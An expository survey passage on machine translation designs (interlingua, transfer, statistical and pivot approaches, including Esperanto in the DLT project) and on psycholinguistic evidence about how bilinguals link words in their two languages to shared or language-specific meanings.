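Supporters of an interlingua could answer the "wall" example by breaking concepts into smaller units of meaning. They could keep WALL as a single concept and allow an optional element for German, such as ROOM, rather than replace WALL with two concepts. The English analyser would still produce plain WALL, and the German generator would produce "Wand" because the rest of the representation includes a hanging picture. The engineers would write this rule once for all source languages, whereas a transfer system might need it eight times. They could also leave the age of Sam's brother open, as Richens left open whether a Chinese noun was singular or plural.

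I think this is a good reply when one language's word covers two words of another. It helps less when the two languages make distinctions that don't line up. Japanese has several expressions for "thank you", and the choice can depend on whether the other person was obliged to help and how much effort it took. English has its own variations, such as "thanks a million", which don't match the Japanese ones.

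Designers who break word meanings into basic units also have to decide where to stop. Yorick Wilks built an experimental English–French system with about 70 such units. Hutchins describes its entry for "drink" as an action, preferably by an animate thing, that causes a liquid to be inside that thing through an opening. The entry doesn't specify the mouth because Wilks didn't need it for his purposes, though another purpose might require it. *Machine Translation Engines* invites readers to find a set of units that would distinguish "eat", "drink", "gobble up" and "feed on", or chairs from stools. Decomposition reduces the number of basic concepts, but designers still have to choose arbitrarily which ones to include.

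Another reply is to restrict the subject. Technical fields often have an agreed terminology, so the designers of an interlingua can use concepts that specialists have already defined. TITUS and KANT succeeded under such restrictions, but so did transfer systems. METEO, a simplified offshoot of a Montreal transfer system, began translating Canadian weather forecasts from English into French in 1976. It handled 1,500 to 2,000 short reports a day and failed on about 20% of them, mostly because of typing, spelling and punctuation errors in the English. These successes are therefore better evidence for restricting the language than for either design.

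Dorr's marker on "gustar" replaces a separate rule for every language paired with Spanish, so it is a strong reply to one part of the transfer argument. But it doesn't help with German "Wand" and English "wall", because the two words convey different information.

By the early 1980s the two sides had moved closer together, and Hutchins saw considerable agreement on transfer systems that borrowed some features of an interlingua to keep the transfer modules simple. In *Enriching Lexical Transfer With Cross-Linguistic Semantic Features*, subtitled "How to Do Interlingua without Interlingua", Nasr, Rambow and colleagues later proposed adding shared features of meaning to transfer rules.

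### After handwritten rules

Statistical translation overtook both camps before either had won. Instead of writing rules, engineers estimated probabilities from large collections of text. To translate an English sentence e into German, an early statistical system looked for the German sentence g with the highest value of

p(g) × p(e | g)

Engineers estimated p(g), the probability of the German sentence g, from German text. They estimated p(e | g), the probability that e is the English translation of g, from documents in both languages.

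In "The picture hangs on the wall", the second term hardly helps to choose between "Wand" and "Mauer", because both usually become "wall" in English. The first term favors "Wand", because German texts mention pictures on a "Wand" far more often than on a "Mauer". So the system chooses the word using its knowledge of German alone, as the interlingua side had suggested a generator could. But it has no neutral representation of meaning, and its translation probabilities are specific to English and German, as the transfer side would have expected.

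Researchers had still learned from the dispute that grammatical relations are much easier to make neutral than vocabulary. CETA, METALS and Ariane-78 all used fairly abstract relations between words but relied on bilingual dictionaries for the words themselves. Researchers had also learned that a system can be neutral in some respects and specific to a pair of languages in others, so the choice between interlingua and transfer is partly a matter of degree.

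Escolano and colleagues (2021) and Purason and Tättar (2022) varied how many parameters a neural translation network shared across languages. Summarising the results in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) write that fully shared representations did worse than those with at least some language-specific components. The systems were fairly small and learned mainly from translated sentences. Brinton and colleagues add that engineers usually had to impose a neutral representation on such systems through training, which reduced performance.

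These results are evidence against the view that languages share everything, but they give the transfer view only limited support. A component for German that works with every other language resembles the analysers and generators that both camps used, not a transfer module. The same is true of the language-specific neurons that researchers have found in language models.

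## The case for a dominant language as go-between

Engineers can translate through an ordinary language instead of searching for neutral concepts or writing rules for every language pair. To translate Portuguese into Finnish, they can run a Portuguese–English system and feed its output into an English–Finnish one. They usually choose English as the pivot because people have translated far more text into and out of English than between Portuguese and Finnish, so each system has more examples to learn from.

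Google's Portuguese–Spanish results suggest that translating through English may lower quality only slightly on average. But an average can obscure mistakes that only translating through English would cause.

### The marks English leaves

French speakers say "tu" to a friend and "vous" to a stranger, and Spanish speakers choose between "tú" and "usted" in much the same way. English has only "you". When French is translated into Spanish through English, "Tu viens demain ?" becomes "Are you coming tomorrow?", and the English–Spanish system then has to guess between "¿Vienes mañana?" and "¿Viene usted mañana?". A direct system could have carried the choice over from the French. Gender can be lost too, as when "ma voisine" (my female neighbour) becomes "my neighbour", which may then be translated as "mi vecino" (my male neighbour).

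English can also add an ambiguity that neither of the other languages has. Spanish "murciélago" and French "chauve-souris" both mean the flying animal, but English "bat" can also mean the bat used to hit a ball. If a Spanish–French system translates "murciélago" as "batte", French for a baseball bat, the mistake almost certainly came through English. This is better evidence of a pivot than a wrong "tú", because an interlingua that did not record politeness would also produce a wrong "tú".

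Ordinary errors also accumulate. If each step gets 90% of sentences right and the two steps fail independently, the chain gets 81% right (0.9 × 0.9). The true figure could be as high as 90% if both steps fail on the same sentences, or as low as 80% if they never do. This calculation leaves out the problem with "tu". "Are you coming tomorrow?" is a correct English translation, so both steps can be right and the final Spanish can still be wrong.

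### Esperanto in the middle

The Dutch software company BSO tried a different pivot in the 1980s. In its DLT (Distributed Language Translation) project, the sender's computer would translate a text into Esperanto, asking the author about ambiguous passages. Each recipient's computer would then translate the Esperanto into the recipient's language. BSO's linguists modified Esperanto to make its grammar less ambiguous. They built a prototype for English to French, but it never became a product.

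DLT's Esperanto is hard to classify. It looks like an interlingua because it belongs to no country, its grammar is very regular, and the linguists could change it where it caused trouble. But they preferred it to a formal notation because people already use it to talk about almost anything, whereas nobody knew whether Richens's 50 to 100 elements could express everything a text might contain.

But Esperanto is still a language that forces particular choices. Its nouns have to be singular or plural, so translating from Chinese to Japanese through Esperanto runs into the same problem as translating through English. Its usual word for "you", "vi", covers both "tu" and "vous". Like German, it has two words for "wall" ("muro" and "vando"), so a program translating from English to French might have to make a choice that neither language requires. DLT also had rules for converting source structures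 into Esperanto ones and Esperanto structures into target ones, which made it two transfer systems in a row.

DLT was therefore closer to a pivot system, though Esperanto was a better pivot than English. Each time the linguists left a choice open in Esperanto, or added a distinction it lacked, they moved it a little closer to an interlingua.

### The first language as a pivot

Psychologists have asked whether people use their first language in a similar way. Mary Potter and colleagues (1984), in *Lexical and Conceptual Representation in Beginning and More Proficient Bilinguals*, compared two models. In the word-association model, a second-language word is linked only to its first-language translation, so a person reaches its meaning through that translation. In the concept-mediation model, words in both languages are linked directly to the same concepts.

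The two models make different predictions about whether naming a picture in a second language takes longer than translating a word into it. Suppose an English speaker has to name a picture of a dog in Spanish. On the word-association model, the speaker recognises the dog, finds the word "dog" and goes from there to "perro". Someone translating the written word "dog" doesn't have to recognise a picture or find the English word for it, and so should be faster. On the concept-mediation model, both tasks require going from the concept to "perro", so they should take about the same time. Potter and colleagues found no advantage for translation, either in fluent Chinese–English bilinguals or in American students with limited French, but Kroll and Curley (1988) found one in learners at an earlier stage.

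Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart (1994) combined the two models in *Category Interference in Translation and Picture Naming*. Their Revised Hierarchical Model has a separate store of words for each language and one store of concepts for both. L1 words have strong links to concepts, while L2 words have weak ones at first. The link from an L2 word to its L1 translation is also strong, because learners usually memorise new words by their translations. The link in the opposite direction is weaker. Beginners therefore understand L2 words through their L1, as Ferré, Obrador and Demestre explain in *Are Translation Equivalents Always Activated When Bilinguals Perform a Task* (2023). As learners become more proficient, the direct links between L2 words and concepts get stronger, and learners depend less on translation.

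Kroll and Stewart found that fluent Dutch–English bilinguals translated faster from English into Dutch than from Dutch into English. According to the model, they could use the strong link between words when translating into Dutch, but had to go through the concept when translating into English. Kroll and Stewart also compared mixed lists of words with lists from a single category, such as fruit. The single-category lists slowed translation into English but not into Dutch. Similar concepts seem to compete when a person has to pick one after another, so this difference suggests that only translation into English involved concepts.

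This is reasonable evidence for a shortcut between words, but it comes from people who were asked to translate. Someone might replace "apple" with "appel" without thinking of an apple, and still understand "apple" directly when reading a story.

### Five objections and a reply

Brysbaert and Duyck (2010), in *Is it time to leave behind the Revised Hierarchical Model*, raised five objections to the model. They saw little evidence that bilinguals have separate word stores or that they can search the words of one language without involving the other. For example, Dutch–English bilinguals took an average of 657 milliseconds to respond to words with different meanings in the two languages, such as "room" (Dutch for cream), compared with 577 milliseconds for control words. If they could have ignored one language, the second meaning should not have slowed them down.

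Eye movements provide similar evidence. Spivey and Marian (1999), in *Cross Talk Between Native and Second Languages*, gave Russian–English bilinguals spoken instructions to pick up objects, using only one language in each session. They glanced more often at an object whose name in the other language began with similar sounds than at a control object. In a later English version, people who heard "shark" tended to look at a balloon, which is "sharik" in Russian.

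Brysbaert and Duyck also argued that links between translations would interfere with recognising words. In many theories of reading, similar words compete until one is sufficiently more active than the others. If "perro" made "dog" more active, it would strengthen one of its own competitors.

Their fourth objection was that L2 words have stronger links to meaning than the model proposes. Duyck and Brysbaert (2004) had found that Dutch–French bilinguals translated words for small numbers faster than words for large numbers, in both directions. A link between two words should not depend on the size of the number, so these bilinguals probably used the meaning even when they translated into their L1. The fifth objection was that some parts of a word's meaning depend on the language, which is the starting point for models of partly overlapping meaning.

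The fourth objection is the most serious for the go-between view because, if correct, it means bilinguals don't need their first language to reach meaning. The others mostly concern how bilinguals store and recognise words, and a person could keep all their words in one store and still understand "perro" by way of "dog".

In *The Revised Hierarchical Model*, Kroll, van Hell and colleagues (2010) accepted that fifteen years of findings required some revisions. But they argued that models of word recognition alone could not explain how learners connect new words to meanings, or how a person's history of learning a language affects the way they process it. They also described their model as mainly about producing words, while Brysbaert and Duyck had concentrated on recognising them.

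In response, Brysbaert, Verreyt and Duyck (2010), in *Models as hypothesis generators and models as roadmaps*, counted how other researchers had used the model. They examined 166 empirical articles published between 1994 and 2009, leaving out those by anyone involved in the dispute. Half of the articles were about perception, so many researchers had evidently taken the model to apply to it. The results varied a lot between the model's claims:

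| Claim | Articles in favour | Articles against | Articles that only mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 and L2 processing are asymmetric | 29 | 25 | 10 |
| Processing changes with L2 proficiency | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| Both languages use one conceptual system | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| People can access one language selectively | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A count like this gives weak and strong experiments equal weight, but it suggests that the shift with proficiency is better supported than the asymmetry for which the model is best known. Some researchers also keep the model for practical reasons. *Translation direction and word familiarity in word translation*, a brain-imaging study of Japanese learners of English, uses it despite the criticism because the main alternative assumes that both languages have the same script.

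### Chinese words behind English ones

The best-known evidence that people translate without noticing comes from Guillaume Thierry and Yan Jing Wu (2007), in *Brain Potentials Reveal Unconscious Translation During Foreign-Language Comprehension*. They gave Chinese–English bilinguals pairs of English words and asked whether they were related in meaning. In half the pairs, the Chinese translations shared a syllable. "Train" and "ham", for example, have nothing obvious in common, but in Mandarin they are "huo che" and "huo tui".

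The whole experiment was in English because, as *Sub-Lexical Processing of Chinese–English Bilinguals* explains, Thierry and Wu thought that showing people both languages would inevitably activate both. They measured the N400, a negative voltage on the scalp that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is smaller when the previous word has made the new one easier to process.

The N400 was smaller when the Chinese translations shared a syllable, whether or not the English words were related in meaning. The participants did not notice the repetition, and it had no detectable effect on their speed or accuracy. The N400 effect also appeared in Chinese speakers who read the Chinese translations, but not in English speakers who knew no Chinese. *Found in translation* (Oppenheim, Wu and Thierry, 2018) puts it at about 1 microvolt, roughly half the effect of a relation in meaning.

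Other experiments have found similar effects. *Electrophysiological correlates of masked orthographic and phonological priming in Chinese–English bilinguals* describes one in which a masked English word appeared just before a string of letters, and people had to decide whether the string was an English word. They responded faster to pairs such as "east" and "thing", whose translations, "dong" and "dongxi", begin with the same character. Users of American Sign Language also recognised related English words faster when the signs for them were similar.

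Costa, Pannunzi and colleagues (2016), in *Do bilinguals automatically activate their native language*, offered an explanation that does not require Chinese to be active during the experiment. When a Chinese speaker first learns "train", the word activates "huo che". This activates the similar-sounding "huo tui", which activates "ham". Because "train" and "ham" are active at nearly the same time, a link forms between them. The link could remain after the learner stops using Chinese to read English, so the experiment might be detecting a trace of how they learned English.

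They tested this idea with a simulation of six words, "train", "ham", "apple" and their Chinese translations. At the start, the only link was between "huo che" and "huo tui". During training, the program activated an English word strongly and its translation less strongly, then strengthened the links into any word whose activity passed a threshold. Each increase in the strength w of a link followed the rule

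Δw = r × f(a) × (1 − w) × 2 / (1 + exp(t / 6000))

Here r is a random number between 0 and 0.001, a is the activity of the word at the other end of the link, f(a) rises from 0 to 1 as that activity increases, and t is the number of training trials so far. The last factor slows learning over time, falling from 1 at the start to about 0.013 after 30,000 trials.

After training, "train" activated "ham" more than "apple". Costa and colleagues then disconnected the Chinese words and found nearly the same difference, which suggested that links between English words were enough to produce it.

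Oppenheim and colleagues, two of whom had run the original experiment, obtained the code and found that Costa and colleagues had cut only the links from English to Chinese. These links had never developed, because Chinese words received an input of 15 during training, below the threshold of 20 for strengthening the links into them. In the test, the program still activated "huo che" directly and the links from Chinese to English still worked, so Chinese was still contributing to the result.

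When Oppenheim and colleagues cut the links in both directions and stopped activating the translation, the effect almost disappeared. The difference between "ham" and "apple" fell from 0.37 standard deviations to 0.046, with average activities of 4.98 and 4.82. They also pointed out that links in the simulation could only get stronger. If unused links could weaken, the one between "train" and "ham" would fade unless Chinese kept strengthening it.

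This is a convincing reply to the simulation, but it does not rule out the idea behind it. A different model might produce stronger links within English, and Costa and colleagues presented theirs only as a proof of concept. Still, a leftover link between two unrelated words would have to be surprisingly strong to produce half the effect of a real relation in meaning, so the simpler explanation is probably that the Chinese words become active.

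### Whether understanding depends on the first language

Even if reading "train" activates "huo che", this does not show that the reader understands "train" through Chinese. There are at least three possible routes:

- "train" → "huo che" → the idea of a train
- "train" → the idea of a train → "huo che"
- "train" → the idea of a train, and separately "train" → "huo che"

Only the first is L1 mediation. The other two are co-activation, and all three predict the effect that Thierry and Wu found. To tell mediation from co-activation, a researcher needs to know whether understanding would fail without the Chinese word. The same problem arises with the English words that researchers have found in the middle layers of language models.

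Some cases of co-activation have nothing to do with mediation. The Russian for "shark" is "akula", so "sharik", which only sounds like "shark", could not have helped anyone understand the instruction "pick up the shark". *Bilingual Brains Learn to Use L2 Alliterations Covertly like Poets* reports that Chinese learners of English activated English words while reading Chinese. Only advanced learners did this, and it would be very odd to conclude that they had started to understand Chinese through English.

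Later work by Wu and Thierry also gives a hint that readers can understand English without activating Chinese. They found no effect of the hidden repetition when the first English word was negative, such as "failure". If understanding depended on the translation, the participants should have needed it for these words too. But the Chinese word might have been active too briefly to show up in the N400.

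Timing gives more direct evidence. Taomei Guo and colleagues (2012) asked fairly proficient Chinese–English bilinguals to decide whether one word was the translation of another. Incorrect words related in meaning to the correct translation changed the N400, while those that looked like it changed only a later brain response, between 500 and 700 milliseconds. The researchers concluded that participants had reached the meaning first and the translation afterwards.

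Ferré and colleagues tested whether the task itself caused people to translate. Their participants had learned both Catalan and Spanish in early childhood and spoke them equally well. They saw a Catalan word such as "fang" (mud) followed by the Spanish word "burro" (donkey), which looks like "barro", the Spanish for mud. When they had to decide whether the second word translated the first, they took 66 milliseconds longer to reject "burro" after "fang" than after an unrelated word, evidently because they had thought of "barro". As in the Chinese study, the resemblance affected only the later brain response.

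A second group saw the same pairs but only had to decide whether the second word was a real Spanish word. A related first word, such as "cavall" (horse), made them 28 milliseconds faster. The resemblance between "burro" and "barro" had no reliable effect on their responses or brain activity, although both languages were in use. So these bilinguals seem to have understood the Catalan words without activating the Spanish translations.

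The second experiment is the stronger evidence against mediation. The timing in the first is harder to interpret because Ferré and colleagues measured it from when the Spanish word appeared, after participants had already read the Catalan one. Neither experiment provides much evidence about people who learned their second language late.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical pathway from L2 to L1 activation in intermediate proficient bilinguals*, reached a different conclusion about Chinese speakers with intermediate English. They showed participants pairs of English words and asked whether exactly one word contained two vowels in a row, as "train" does. The task drew attention to spelling and away from meaning. Repeated characters in the Chinese translations affected brain activity about 200 milliseconds after a word appeared, while whether the English words were related in meaning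 had no significant effect until about 400 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues inferred that the participants had activated Chinese words before reaching the meaning.

This result calls for caution. Finding no significant early effect of meaning does not prove that meaning was inactive, and a task designed to suppress meaning is a poor guide to ordinary reading. The repeated characters also made the N400 larger, whereas Thierry and Wu found that they made it smaller, and Yang and colleagues had expected the same. The paper reports identical statistics for reaction times and the earliest brain response, so at least one set is presumably a copying error. Even if the order is right, Chinese could have become active early through a separate route that the participants did not need for understanding.

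The case for mediation is strongest for beginners. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which less proficient Chinese–English bilinguals read an English word and then a Chinese one. Reading "bad", which translates as 坏, helped them recognise 杯 (glass), which shares part of its written form with 坏. Words related only in meaning did not help. The word-association model predicts this result, since the participants showed signs of having reached the Chinese translation but not the meaning. However, reading Chinese during the experiment may have encouraged them to translate. Other studies have found direct access to meaning even at low proficiency, so beginners may use both routes.

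## The case for shared meaning that each language alters

In the Revised Hierarchical Model, words from both languages lead to a single store of concepts, so "perro" and "dog" share one meaning. Brysbaert and Duyck objected that part of a word's meaning depends on the language, as with German "Wand" and English "wall". Many psychologists therefore hold some version of the modulated view, that the two languages share most of their meanings but each alters them.

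### Three kinds of bilingual

In *Languages in Contact* (1953), the linguist Uriel Weinreich described three possible ways a bilingual's words connect to their meanings, using English "book" and Russian "kniga" as his example. In coordinate bilingualism, each word has its own meaning. In compound bilingualism, both words have the same meaning. In subordinate bilingualism, later called L1 mediation, the speaker reaches the meaning of "kniga" only through the word "book".

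Weinreich thought the subordinate arrangement came from learning one language through another, as a pupil does with lists of translations. The usual accounts of how people develop the other two arrangements, coordinate and compound, owe a lot to the psychologists Susan Ervin and Charles Osgood (1954). A child who speaks Russian at home and English at school should become a coordinate bilingual, because she meets "kniga" and "book" in different situations. A child whose parents use both words for the same books should become a compound bilingual.

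Bilinguals are difficult to classify this way because one person can fit more than one description. Weinreich himself allowed that a bilingual might merge the meanings of some pairs of words and keep others apart. By 1970 an article titled *“Compound” and “Coordinate” Bilingualism* had called the distinction "A Conceptual Artifact" in its subtitle. Psychologists began to ask instead how much meaning each pair of words shares, although researchers have recently revived the three types to describe language models.

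### Counting shared units of meaning

Annette de Groot (1992) proposed that a word connects to many small units of meaning instead of one concept. For "dog", these might include being an animal, barking and living with people. A word and its translation connect to sets of units that overlap but need not be identical. *Language Mediated Concept Activation in Bilingual Memory Facilitates Cognitive Flexibility* (Kharkhurin, 2017) describes a later version of the model in which both languages use the same pool of units but each has its own word entries. The Spanish word "perro" may therefore connect to a different selection of these shared units than "dog" does.

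De Groot argued that translations of concrete words share more units than translations of abstract words. Dogs are much the same in Madrid and London, but people learn what "honour" means mostly from how those around them use the word.

The model predicts different amounts of priming, which is the speeding-up of a response to one word by an earlier word. Suppose the first word activates all its units, and the response to the second word depends on how many of its own units are already active:

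share already active = units the two words have in common / units of the second word

Suppose also that each 10% saves 5 milliseconds. With invented counts, the results would be:

| First word → second word | Units of the second word | Units in common | Share already active | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" → "perro" (dog) | 10 | 9 | 90% | 45 ms |
| "honour" → "honor" (honour) | 10 | 5 | 50% | 25 ms |
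| "dog" → "gato" (cat) | 10 | 3 | 30% | 15 ms |

If each pair of translations shared a single concept, the first two rows should show the same saving. De Groot found that bilinguals translated concrete words faster than abstract ones. But people often process concrete words faster within one language too, so the difference could have little to do with overlap between languages.

### Why priming is stronger in one direction

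The usual experiment works like the one with "east" and "thing", except that the masked word, shown for about 50 milliseconds, is in the bilingual's other language. Unbalanced bilinguals recognise an L2 word faster after its L1 translation, but the effect is much smaller from L2 to L1. Wen and van Heuven (2016), in *Non-cognate translation priming in masked priming lexical decision experiments*, cite an earlier review in which the average speed-up was 41 milliseconds from L1 to L2 and 9 milliseconds from L2 to L1. Only 8 of 21 experiments had found a reliable effect from L2 to L1.

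Chen and Zhou (2022), in *The Mental Lexicon Features of the Hakka-Mandarin Dialect Bilingual*, present this asymmetry as a problem for the Revised Hierarchical Model. They argue that if translations shared all their meaning, priming should be equally strong in both directions.

*The role of polysemy in masked semantic and translation priming* (Finkbeiner, Forster and colleagues, 2004) explained it with the sense model, which counts the different senses of a word. An English speaker might know ten senses of "head", including the head of a person, a company and a queue, but only four of Spanish "cabeza", all of which "head" also has. Reading "head" activates all four senses of "cabeza", while reading "cabeza" activates only four of the ten senses of "head". By the rule above, the time saved would be 50 and 20 milliseconds. The sense model adds that priming requires activating a large enough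 proportion of the second word's senses, so activating 40% might save no time.

Finkbeiner and colleagues tested the idea within English, using pairs such as "head", which has many senses, and "skull", which has few. "Head" made "skull" easier to recognise, but "skull" did not help with "head". When people had to decide whether a word belonged to a category, priming worked in both directions, both within English and between languages. The explanation is that a category such as parts of the body makes the "head of a company" sense irrelevant, so "skull" activates a larger share of the relevant senses. The results within English are useful evidence because slow reading of a second language can't explain them. But "head" is also much more common than "skull", so familiarity may have contributed.

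The strict version of the sense model, which predicts no priming from L2 to L1, now looks wrong. Wen and van Heuven combined 64 results from 24 articles, measuring each effect as the average time saved divided by how much that saving varied between participants. The effect was 0.86 from L1 to L2 and 0.31 from L2 to L1, and both were reliable. This fits Schoonbaert and colleagues' earlier version of de Groot's model, in which L2 words have fewer units of meaning and therefore produce some priming, but less than L1 words do.

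Many of the earlier failures may have come from small experiments. The number of words in each condition ranged from 12 to 80, and this number accounted for about 75% of the variation between studies of L2-to-L1 priming. Wen and van Heuven calculate that an experiment needs 66 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the average L2-to-L1 effect, compared with 10 for L1-to-L2. They included only published studies, so the true averages could be lower.

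The asymmetry could come from reading speed rather than missing senses. People read L2 words more slowly, so a hidden L2 word may not have time to activate its meaning. Allen, Conklin and Van Heuven (2015), in *Making sense of the Sense Model*, separated the two explanations with words Japanese borrowed from English. "Burashi", from "brush", means only the tool, while English "brush" can also mean brushing one's teeth or touching something lightly. The L2 word here has more senses than the L1 word, so seeing "brush" should activate everything "burashi" means. The sense model therefore predicts strong priming from English to Japanese.

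Thirty-eight Japanese students recognised Japanese words no faster after a hidden English translation than after an unrelated English word, averaging 537 milliseconds in both cases. In the other direction, they recognised English words 29 milliseconds faster after a Japanese translation. This advantage was no smaller for words like "brush" than for words like "banana", which have about the same meaning in both languages. Both results contradict the sense model and favour slow reading as the explanation. However, the students rated their English at only 5.1 out of 10, and another study of borrowed words in Japanese found priming from English.

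Slow reading does not easily explain some results either. Chen and Zhou describe an experiment by Yi and colleagues on people who spoke Mandarin and Cantonese equally well, in which priming still went only from the variety they had learned first to the other. The asymmetry is therefore real, but it is weak evidence that the two languages have different meanings, since a bilingual with completely shared meanings could show it too.

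### Naming bottles and dishes

Researchers can also study overlap by asking people what they call things, without timing them. A French speaker may call a wine bottle "bouteille" and a small perfume bottle "flacon", while a Dutch speaker may call both "fles". Someone who speaks both languages can keep the two ways of grouping bottles separate or let them merge.

Eef Ameel and colleagues (2005) asked Belgians who spoke mainly French, Belgians who spoke mainly Dutch, and bilinguals to name pictures of household containers and dishes. The bilinguals named them in both languages. If the bilinguals kept separate meanings, their French names should have matched those of the French speakers and their Dutch names those of the Dutch speakers. If they had merged the meanings completely, their French and Dutch names should have divided up the objects identically. The result was closer to the second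 prediction. The bilinguals' two sets of names agreed with each other more than the French speakers' names agreed with the Dutch speakers' names, although small differences remained.

This is some of the best behavioural evidence for the modulated view. The convergence counts against a separate set of meanings for each language, though the small differences suggest that the meanings haven't merged completely. The convergence also means that bilinguals use French words slightly differently from other French speakers, much as the bilingual models in *Double Trouble* placed English concepts differently from English-only models.

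It is less clear how the convergence develops. Storms, Ameel and Malt (2015) compared children of different ages and concluded that bilinguals' naming in their two languages becomes more similar as they grow up. *Development of cross-language lexical influence* (2017), a commentary, argues that naming in the two languages diverges with age, after allowing for the fact that younger children know fewer words and vary more in what they call each object. A child who calls every container "bottle" in English and "fles" in Dutch has perfectly matching categories only because they haven't yet learned the finer distinctions.

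Bilinguals' judgements of relatedness provide further evidence. A review by Marian and Hayakawa (2025) describes a study in which Hebrew–English bilinguals, tested in English, rated "dish" and "tool" as more closely related than they otherwise would, apparently because Hebrew "kli" can mean either. The English words may have permanently changed meaning for these people, or "kli" may have become active while they made the rating, as "huo che" seems to do when Chinese speakers read "train". The review also reports that Spanish–English bilinguals rated unrelated pictures, such as a cloud and a present, as more related than English speakers did. That test showed no words, but people tend to name pictures silently, so words from both languages could still have been active.

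### Feeling and remembering in two languages

The same content can affect a bilingual differently in each language. Catherine Harris and colleagues (2003) measured native Turkish speakers' skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, while they heard or read words and phrases in Turkish and English. Taboo words and childhood reprimands, such as "Shame on you!", produced a stronger response in Turkish than in English.

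Albert Costa and colleagues (2014) asked people whether they would push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five others. About 20% said yes when asked in their native language and 33% when asked in a foreign one. The facts of the case were the same in both languages, so a plausible explanation is that pushing the man felt less terrible in the foreign language. But reading a foreign language also takes more effort, which might make people think more carefully or miss details.

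Memory depends on language as well. Viorica Marian and Ulric Neisser (2000) asked Russian–English bilinguals to describe events from their lives in response to single-word prompts. They recalled more events from the Russian-speaking part of their lives when interviewed in Russian, and more from the English-speaking part when interviewed in English. Marian and Margarita Kaushanskaya (2007) later asked Mandarin–English bilinguals to name a statue of someone standing with a raised arm and looking into the distance. They were more likely to say the Statue of Liberty when asked in English and a statue of Mao when asked in Mandarin.

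These findings are solid evidence that language affects what comes to mind, but they don't require meanings to differ between languages. A smell or a place can also bring back memories without having its own store of concepts. The bilinguals could also describe their Russian childhoods in English, but did so less often. The emotional results are closer to a difference in meaning, particularly if the feeling attached to a reprimand is one of its units of meaning. Someone who thinks meaning is completely shared could reply that the feeling belongs to memories of hearing the Turkish words.

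### Sharing sentence structure

Bilinguals may also share grammar between their languages. People who have just heard or used a passive sentence are more likely to use another one, even about something unrelated. Hartsuiker, Pickering and Veltkamp, in *Is syntax shared between languages?*, used this tendency to test Spanish–English bilinguals. Two people took turns describing pictures. One worked for the experimenters and followed a script in Spanish. The participant then described a different picture in English, and could say either "The taxi chases the truck" or "The truck is chased by the taxi".

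*Is Syntax Separate or Shared Between Languages?* (2004) reports that participants used considerably more English passives after a Spanish passive than after a control sentence with no object. Spanish active sentences that put the object first, an order the experimenters treated as impossible in English, had no detectable effect. If people had only been copying the order in which the Spanish sentence mentioned things, these sentences should also have led to more English passives, since a passive also mentions the thing acted on first. The structure itself therefore seems to have carried over from Spanish to English.

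*Cross-linguistic syntactic priming in bilingual children* (2010) reports that children, too, produced more English passives after hearing Spanish ones.

Reading gives similar results. *Hello mon ami, do you speak Anglais?*, an article on the Psychonomic Society's website, describes an experiment by Mathieu Declerck and colleagues (2020). They showed French–English bilinguals four words, some French and some English, for 200 milliseconds and asked them to report one. The bilinguals did better with grammatical sequences such as "ses feet sont big" ("his feet are big") than with scrambled ones such as "sont feet ses big". Since each sentence contained words from both languages, readers must have combined French and English words in one structure very quickly.

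Shared grammar makes it plausible that meaning is partly shared too, with one structure where the languages match and separate structures where they differ, although a bilingual could in principle share one without the other. Sharing also seems to depend on experience. Sarah Bernolet and colleagues (2013) studied Dutch speakers choosing between English phrases like "the nun's hat" and "the hat of the nun", and found that Dutch sentences influenced the choice more in people who knew English better. This suggests that late learners start with separate structures and gradually merge them.

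### Whether "partly shared" can be wrong

Critics can object that "partly shared" covers everything between no overlap and complete overlap. If a Spanish word greatly speeds up responses to an English one, a researcher can say the two share many units of meaning, and if it doesn't, that they share few. Nobody can see the units, so the researcher could choose the counts to fit any result, as in the table above.

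Supporters reply that their models predict more shared meaning across languages for concrete words than for abstract ones, and for experienced bilinguals than for beginners. These predictions can be proved wrong if researchers measure overlap separately from the behaviour they want to explain. Allen and colleagues did this by having 21 other bilinguals translate the study's words and counting how many different translations each word received. With this measure, the sense model made a definite prediction, which was wrong.

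The evidence about which bilinguals share more meaning between their languages is mixed. Nakayama and colleagues found no priming from the second language to the first in Japanese speakers with moderate English, but found it with the same words in speakers with better English. Dimitropoulou and colleagues (2011) found no such difference between Greek speakers at three levels of English. In a study of 60 Spanish speakers living in an English-speaking country, Chaouch-Orozco and colleagues (2021) found that priming depended on how much the speakers used English, but not measurably on how well they knew it. Even a clear effect of experience would not prove that more experienced bilinguals share more meaning, because practice also makes people read faster.

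The reply therefore works for the specific models but not for the general claim that meanings overlap to some extent, because almost any result would fit that claim. A fairer test of the general claim would compare how much a bilingual's naming of objects differs between two languages with how much it differs between two sessions in the same language. People don't always give an object the same name twice, so a small mismatch between someone's French and Dutch names is evidence that the languages alter meaning only if it is larger than the mismatch between their French names in two sessions.

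## What brain recordings of bilinguals show

Naming and priming experiments can show that a bilingual's two languages share meanings, but not how the brain represents those meanings. Brain recordings give more direct evidence of this, although for a long time their results seemed to conflict.

### Shared regions and selective losses

Illes and colleagues (1999) scanned eight fluent English–Spanish bilinguals while they judged the meanings of words. According to *Intraoperative Brain Mapping in Multilingual Patients*, both languages activated the same parts of the brain, with no detectable difference between them. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* reports that in eight other Spanish–English bilinguals, responses to speech sounds were correlated across the two languages at 64 of 67 electrodes, so some of the overlap between languages has little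 to do with meaning.

Decoding is a stricter test, in which researchers train a program to recognise from brain activity which word someone is processing in one language, then test it on the translations. *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations* describes two such experiments. In one, people silently read words in both languages, and in the other they listened to words and judged whether each referred to something living. Decoding worked across languages in both experiments, but in brain areas that only partly matched.

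Other researchers found that bilinguals' brain activity differs between their languages. Min Xu and colleagues (2017) reported distinct patterns for Chinese and English. In *Unveiling the neuroplastic capacity of the bilingual brain*, a program used brain activity to identify whether people were producing sentences in Spanish or Basque. It scored 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

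These results conflict less than they seem to. Chinese and English look different on the page, and Spanish and Basque sentences have different sounds and word orders. A program could use such differences to identify the language even if the meanings were the same.

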